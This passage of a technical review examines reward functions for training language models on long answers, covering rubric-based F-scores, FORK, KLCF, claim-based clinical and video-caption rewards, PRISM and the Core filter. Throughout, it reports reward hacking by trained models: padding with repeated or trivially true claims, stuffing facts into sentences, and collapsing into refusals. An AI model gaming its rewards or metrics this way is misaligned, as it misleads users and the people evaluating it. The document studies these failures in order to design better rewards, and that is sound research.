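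4. The grader looks at the credits and chooses a threshold for this particular answer. Sentences at or above it count as necessary.
5. In a separate step, the grader checks the facts. One wrong claim makes the whole sentence incorrect.

Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is the Fβ score of precision and recall.

Suppose a rubric for advice on a sprained ankle has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer has four correct sentences. Three of them meet one criterion each, and the fourth is a general remark that meets none, so recall and precision are both 0.75. The model then adds three sentences that repeat its advice to ice the ankle. Four sentences now share the credit for one criterion, so each gets 0.25.

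| Version | Sentences | Necessary | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| With repeats, threshold 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| With repeats, threshold 0.25 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| With repeats, threshold 0.25, duplicates struck out | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the repetition disqualifies even the original sentence about ice. At 0.25, all four sentences pass and repetition raises the score. A high threshold isn't always right, because a criterion that asks for four warning signs may also spread its credit over four sentences, all of them useful. Since these cases can't be distinguished by credit alone, the instructions tell the grader to choose the threshold and then strike out any sentence that only repeats an earlier one. The formulas leave out this last step.

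FORK also raises the break-even probability above zero. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, half of which count towards precision, and a recall of 0.35. The model could add a sentence that might meet a criterion worth 4% of the rubric's weight. Adding it is justified only if its chance of meeting the criterion is at least 19% with β = 1, or 14% with β = 1.25. A true sentence that meets no criterion counts as a miss, so safe generalities lower FORK's precision score, although they would raise an ordinary one. A useful warning that the rubric's author forgot to include also lowers it.

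### Results on medical and science questions

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, as the grader. After training, GPT-5.4 graded answers to new prompts against the rubrics. It also compared each answer with the original model's, without a rubric, to give the win rate.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
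|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| New criteria at every step (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Preference between whole answers | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| F1 with direct questions about each sentence | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
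| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The abstract reports that the win rate rose from 10.6% with the standard recall-based reward to 68.0%, but 10.6% is the figure for OnlineRubrics. The standard reward's win rate was 3.1%, so the abstract understates the improvement. It also uses the OnlineRubrics figure in place of the standard reward's for HealthBench, where FORK won 74.1% of comparisons and the standard reward won 7.1%.

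The tradeoff was a smaller gain in recall, 9.9 points with FORK versus 13.1 with the standard reward. With β = 1.25, FORK matched the standard reward's recall (35.8) at a precision of 49.0, and its answers were still less than half as long.

GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7. FORK's answers scored 5.20 overall, compared with 4.94 for the original model and 3.29 after training on the standard reward. The gain over the original model came from completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety (6.06 against 5.46). Factual correctness was about the same (4.81 against 4.90), and conciseness was lower (4.49 against 5.58). FORK therefore avoided most of the damage that rubric training does, but its answers were no more accurate than the original model's. Because FORK's answers were 45% longer and the correctness score depends on the number of errors, the error rate per claim may still have fallen.

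The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main figures use Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which favour short answers. With different instructions, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but a variant that measured precision with criteria written in advance for each prompt rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, even though its answers averaged 6,748 characters. The second set of instructions evidently penalizes length much less. Ryu and colleagues left the standard reward out of this second comparison because it had done so badly in the first, so its win rate under those instructions is unknown.

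For science questions they used β = 1.25. FORK won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model, against 38.6% for the standard reward, and its answers were about a third shorter. On ResearchQA, a separate benchmark of scholarly questions, it won 67.1% against 16.1%. Recall on ResearchQA was 48.3 for the original model, 64.4 for the standard reward and 58.9 for FORK, so FORK lost about a third of the standard reward's gain in coverage. The paper calls this a similar level of recall, which understates the difference. A researcher who wants an overview of a field might well prefer the longer answers.

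### Why adding criteria did not work

The two generic criteria required every part of an answer to be needed and every claim to be correct. FORK measures almost the same things, yet adding these criteria to the rubric shortened the answers by only 8%.

One likely reason is that an answer can fail each criterion only once, and a criterion that all the answers fail has no effect on training. The two criteria may also carry too little weight. In a rubric with 26 other criteria of equal weight, they make up 7% of the reward, so an answer gains more from padding that meets three more criteria than it loses by failing both.

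One of the FORK variants supports this explanation. In this variant, the grader judges directly whether each sentence is necessary and correct, and the share of sentences that are both is used as the precision in an F1 score. Its win rate was 44.0%, ten times that of the generic criteria. The variant changed both the unit of judgement and the formula, so the result doesn't show which change mattered more, but the idea behind the criteria was evidently sound.

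Sharing credit among sentences, instead of asking about each one directly, raised the win rate further to 68.0%, but under the second judge's instructions the two versions were nearly equal, at 84.8% and 84.6%. A deletion test gives better evidence for shared credit. Ryu and colleagues took 40 answers with 723 sentences and removed sentences step by step, starting with those labelled unnecessary. Recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone when the labels came from shared credit, but it fell gradually from the start when they came from direct questions.

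Raising the weights of absence-based criteria didn't shorten the answers either. Most of these criteria concern particular mistakes, not padding. OnlineRubrics, which writes new criteria by comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's, achieved the highest recall but kept nearly all of the extra length.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with rules written during training. The main reward comes from a model of human preferences, not a rubric. Every five steps, a language model looks for bad habits that this reward seems to encourage, and each habit found in an answer then lowers its reward by 0.5 points. By the end of training, the score on a counselling benchmark was 3.84, compared with 3.39 without the penalties.

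The reward based on preference between whole answers came closest to FORK. The grader compares each answer with the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together, and the reward is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. This reward had an advantage because the final test is also a comparison with the original model, but FORK still did slightly better. The preference reward was weak on coverage, with a recall of only 27.5, possibly because making an answer more complete doesn't increase the reward once the answer reliably wins.

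### Averages and harmonic means

Ryu and colleagues also tried a simple average of precision and recall. Precision rose slightly, from 53.2 to 55.3, but recall dropped from 32.5 to 26.2, not far above the original model's 22.6.

The formulas help explain the drop. Under a simple average, a point of recall is always worth a point of precision. Under Fβ,

value of a point of recall / value of a point of precision = β² × (precision / recall)²

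At the original model's averages, with β = 1, this ratio is about 4. F1 therefore strongly rewards adding wanted content, while under the average the model can gain just as much by deleting doubtful sentences. An extreme example is an answer with one correct sentence that meets one of 26 criteria. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.04, so its F1 is only 0.07, but its average is 0.52, higher than the 0.43 that FORK's own results would earn.

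Raising β from 1.25 to 2 gave recall even more weight, but recall was no higher, at 35.5, and precision fell from 49.0 to 43.6.

### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

FORK needs a rubric for every prompt. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a method called KLCF that builds a list of wanted facts from what the model already knows. The untrained model answers each question eight times. A program extracts the claims, checks them against Wikipedia and keeps the supported ones, leaving out duplicates and unimportant facts. During training, each item on this checklist is either consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it:

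recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

Neither score changes if the answer includes a made-up claim that isn't on the list. KLCF therefore adds a truthfulness score, the average rating a small model gives all the claims in the answer. That model learned to recognize true claims from examples checked against Wikipedia. The reward is a weighted sum of the three scores, with smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

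The researchers varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. In the table, an answer gets full recall once it has K = 32 supported claims. The first three columns of results come from LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers, and the win rates come from another set, LongFact.

| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | F1@32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
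| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.464 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 36.8% |

Training on the checklist scores alone did not improve precision, as expected, because their formulas do not penalize invented claims. Training on truthfulness alone made the answers accurate but sparse, and the judge preferred the untrained model's answers. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they trained on precision without a relevance term.

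The win rates are less useful for choosing between the fuller versions. On a harder set of questions, raising the weight on truthfulness from 0 to 0.5 increased precision from 0.266 to 0.350 but reduced the win rate from 81.5% to 65.5%, apparently because the judge rewarded detail more than it penalized errors.

KLCF is also fast, because it needs no searches during training. Scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 10.6 for FActScore, a widely used precision score that checks each claim against retrieved text. However, the checklist can only contain facts that the model produced in its eight attempts, so this reward teaches the model to state what it already knows rather than giving it new knowledge.

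### Texts that describe a source

Coverage and precision are easier to measure when a text has to describe one particular source. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* measures both against the conversation between doctor and patient. GPT-4o lists the claims in the conversation, and the reward for a note is ten times the F1 of its precision and its coverage of this list.

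True but trivial statements can raise this F1, because precision counts any claim that the conversation supports. They probably can't raise it much here, because the list comes from the same conversation and should include most of the statements it supports. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 conversations raised precision from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On a separate set of conversations, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697.

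The same evaluation program supplied both the reward and these scores, so a comparison by GPT-5 is a useful check. GPT-5 chose the new notes more often for completeness and brevity, which suggests that padding didn't cause the gains. The two versions were about equal on factuality, although the abstract lists factuality among the improvements. A variant that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 reached nearly the same scores after two passes through the data instead of three.

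A video has no such complete list, because any reference description leaves out many visible details. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give half credit for details that the video supports but the reference lacks. Write C for the number of claims in a caption, M for those that match one of the R reference claims, and U for those that are visible in the video but match nothing. Then:

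precision = (M + 0.5 × U) / C

recall = (M + 0.5 × V) / (R + 0.5 × V), where V is the smaller of U and R − M

reward = 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall − length penalty

The program computes precision and recall separately for each type of detail, such as motion, and then averages them. The limit on V keeps a model from replacing important content with minor details. It caps recall at 1/3 for a caption that matches none of the reference claims, which could otherwise approach a recall of 1 by adding more true details. Gao and colleagues write that their model exploited the version without the limit by adding correct but redundant details, but they give no figures.

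They compared several rewards on DREAM-1K, a benchmark that checks which events a caption describes:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| One score for the whole caption | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Claim precision and recall, no half credit | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Recall term only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| Precision term only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
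| Full reward | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

The full reward greatly improved precision but lowered recall by 2.5 points. Oddly, it also produced higher precision than the precision term alone. Gao and colleagues say that the cost of their reward limited the number of runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A separate test supports the overall gain. Another model answered questions about videos from the captions alone, and it averaged 53.7 across six benchmarks when given captions from the model trained with the full reward, compared with 48.1 for the starting model's captions.

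### Lists that are too long or too short

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, penalize short lists as well as long ones. They trained a model to read another model's internal activity and list the instructions that the other model had received, including hidden ones. Their reward is

coverage − 0.4 × share of unsupported items − length penalty

Coverage is the share of the true instructions that the list contains. The length penalty is zero if the number of items in the list is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the number of true instructions. Outside that range, the penalty is 0.15 for each item over or under the limit. With six true instructions, the range is three to nine items, so the penalty is 0.45 for a list of 12 items and 0.30 for a list of one.

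The upper limit discourages padding with paraphrases, which the judge doesn't count as unsupported. The lower limit discourages merging many instructions into one vague item, which leaves little for the judge to mark as wrong.

Both limits affect how likely a guess must be to be right before adding it raises the expected reward. With six true instructions and five correct items already listed, a sixth item must be more than 29% likely to be right. After nine supported items that leave at least one instruction uncovered, a tenth must be 92% likely to be right. If there are more than six instructions, the penalty for an item beyond the upper limit is larger than any reward the item could add.

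Reinforcement learning with this reward raised coverage from 69.1% to 76.7% and lowered the share of unsupported items from 3.7% to 2.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length penalty, but the results for GPT-5.5 show how large that effect can be. GPT-5.5 saw only the other model's response. On ordinary prompts it recovered 91.9% of the instructions and made no unsupported claims, but its reward was only 0.396. The length penalty must account for the difference of 0.52, which is what a list of five items would lose on a prompt with one instruction. Across all four test sets, GPT-5.5 covered more instructions than the best earlier method (59.0% against 53.6%) but received a lower reward (0.361 against 0.532).

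### Claims that are true but worthless

A precision term discourages false claims, but a model can raise its precision by making claims too obvious to be wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this for FActScore in *Core*. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times in a biography of Joe Biden would earn a perfect score. They trained one version of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to write biographies full of obvious facts, and another to repeat easy facts in different words. They also trained GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, on the obvious facts.

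| Biographies | FActScore | With the Core filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Jiang and colleagues' filter, which is unrelated to TikTok's CoRe, never counts both of two claims if one follows from the other. Among the rest, it favours claims that would surprise someone who knew only that the subject is, say, a person who exists. It can also penalise hedging. A text that says a coin landed heads and also that it landed tails would score 50% under plain precision and zero with the filter. But on medical questions, the filter lowered the score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, so it may also discard claims that readers want. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it stops every way of inflating the score.

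Models can learn to pad answers with true but irrelevant claims without anyone intending it. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the biographies contained such claims. When they removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that writes long answers, although their filter was too strict.

FORK is better protected against padding than KLCF because a sentence that meets no criterion counts against precision. KLCF's truthfulness score is an average over all claims, so adding an obviously true statement raises it. The video reward falls between the two because it gives half credit for a visible but minor detail, which raises precision if it is below 0.5 and lowers it if it is above.

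### Several facts in one sentence

FORK's unit is the sentence, so a model can add content to existing sentences without adding units. The earlier answer had 20 sentences, half of them counted, and a recall of 0.35. Suppose the model adds a clause to one of the counted sentences. If the clause meets a criterion worth 4% of the weight, F1 rises by 0.026. If it is false, the sentence no longer counts and F1 falls by 0.018. If it is true but useless, F1 stays the same. Adding a guess to a sentence that already doesn't count cannot lower F1.

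An experiment with larger units suggests that models respond to this. Ryu and colleagues trained the version with direct questions again, this time treating each line of the answer as a unit, even if it held several sentences. Answers grew from 4,312 characters to 5,775, and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. AffectGPT's lists of emotion words grew for a similar reason, because its metric merged related words before counting them. Counting individual claims would close this loophole but give the grader more units to judge.

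### Short and safe answers

A reward that puts too much weight on precision encourages the model to write very little. The harmonic mean protects against this better than a weighted average does. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, a caption with one claim that matches one of ten reference claims scores 0.73, while a caption with 12 claims, 10 of them visible and 6 of those matching, scores 0.67. The length penalty wouldn't correct this because it is meant to discourage overlong captions. Their trained model didn't go to this extreme, but its lower recall suggests the same tendency.

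Credit for declining to answer creates a similar incentive. KnowRL, another method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing scores higher on average than declining only if the guess has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. When Amatya and colleagues used the published learning rate or skipped a preparatory training stage, the model ended up refusing to answer. The version that KnowRL's developers released declines most SimpleQA questions, but its score on that test still rose from 2.0 to 5.7 because the metric leaves out refusals.

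### Grader errors that count twice

All these rewards rely on a model's judgement of what is true or needed. Before training, Ryu and colleagues compared five possible graders with the majority view of three stronger models on 40 answers. The grader they chose correlated with the stronger models at 0.72 on whether an answer meets a criterion and 0.70 on factual correctness, but only 0.53 on necessity. None of the five exceeded 0.58 on necessity, so they used shared credit instead of asking the grader about necessity directly. They give no such correlation for the labels that shared credit produces. The deletion test supports those labels, but it measures only whether a sentence matters for the rubric, not for the reader.

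The grader judges facts from memory and can mark a claim as uncertain. Only correct sentences count towards precision, so uncertain ones presumably count against the answer. A model would then learn to state facts the grader can confirm rather than specific ones it can't, even when both are true.

Shared credit also depends on which criteria the grader decides the answer meets. If the grader wrongly accepts a criterion, recall goes up, and the sentence that caused the error may then count as necessary, which raises precision too. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such undeserved credit became more common as training with a weak grader went on. GPT-5.4 also judged FORK's answers to be better, so these errors can't explain the whole improvement. Ryu and colleagues could measure how much the errors contributed by using stronger models to recheck the criteria that the trained model was newly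 credited with meeting, as Mahmoud and colleagues did.
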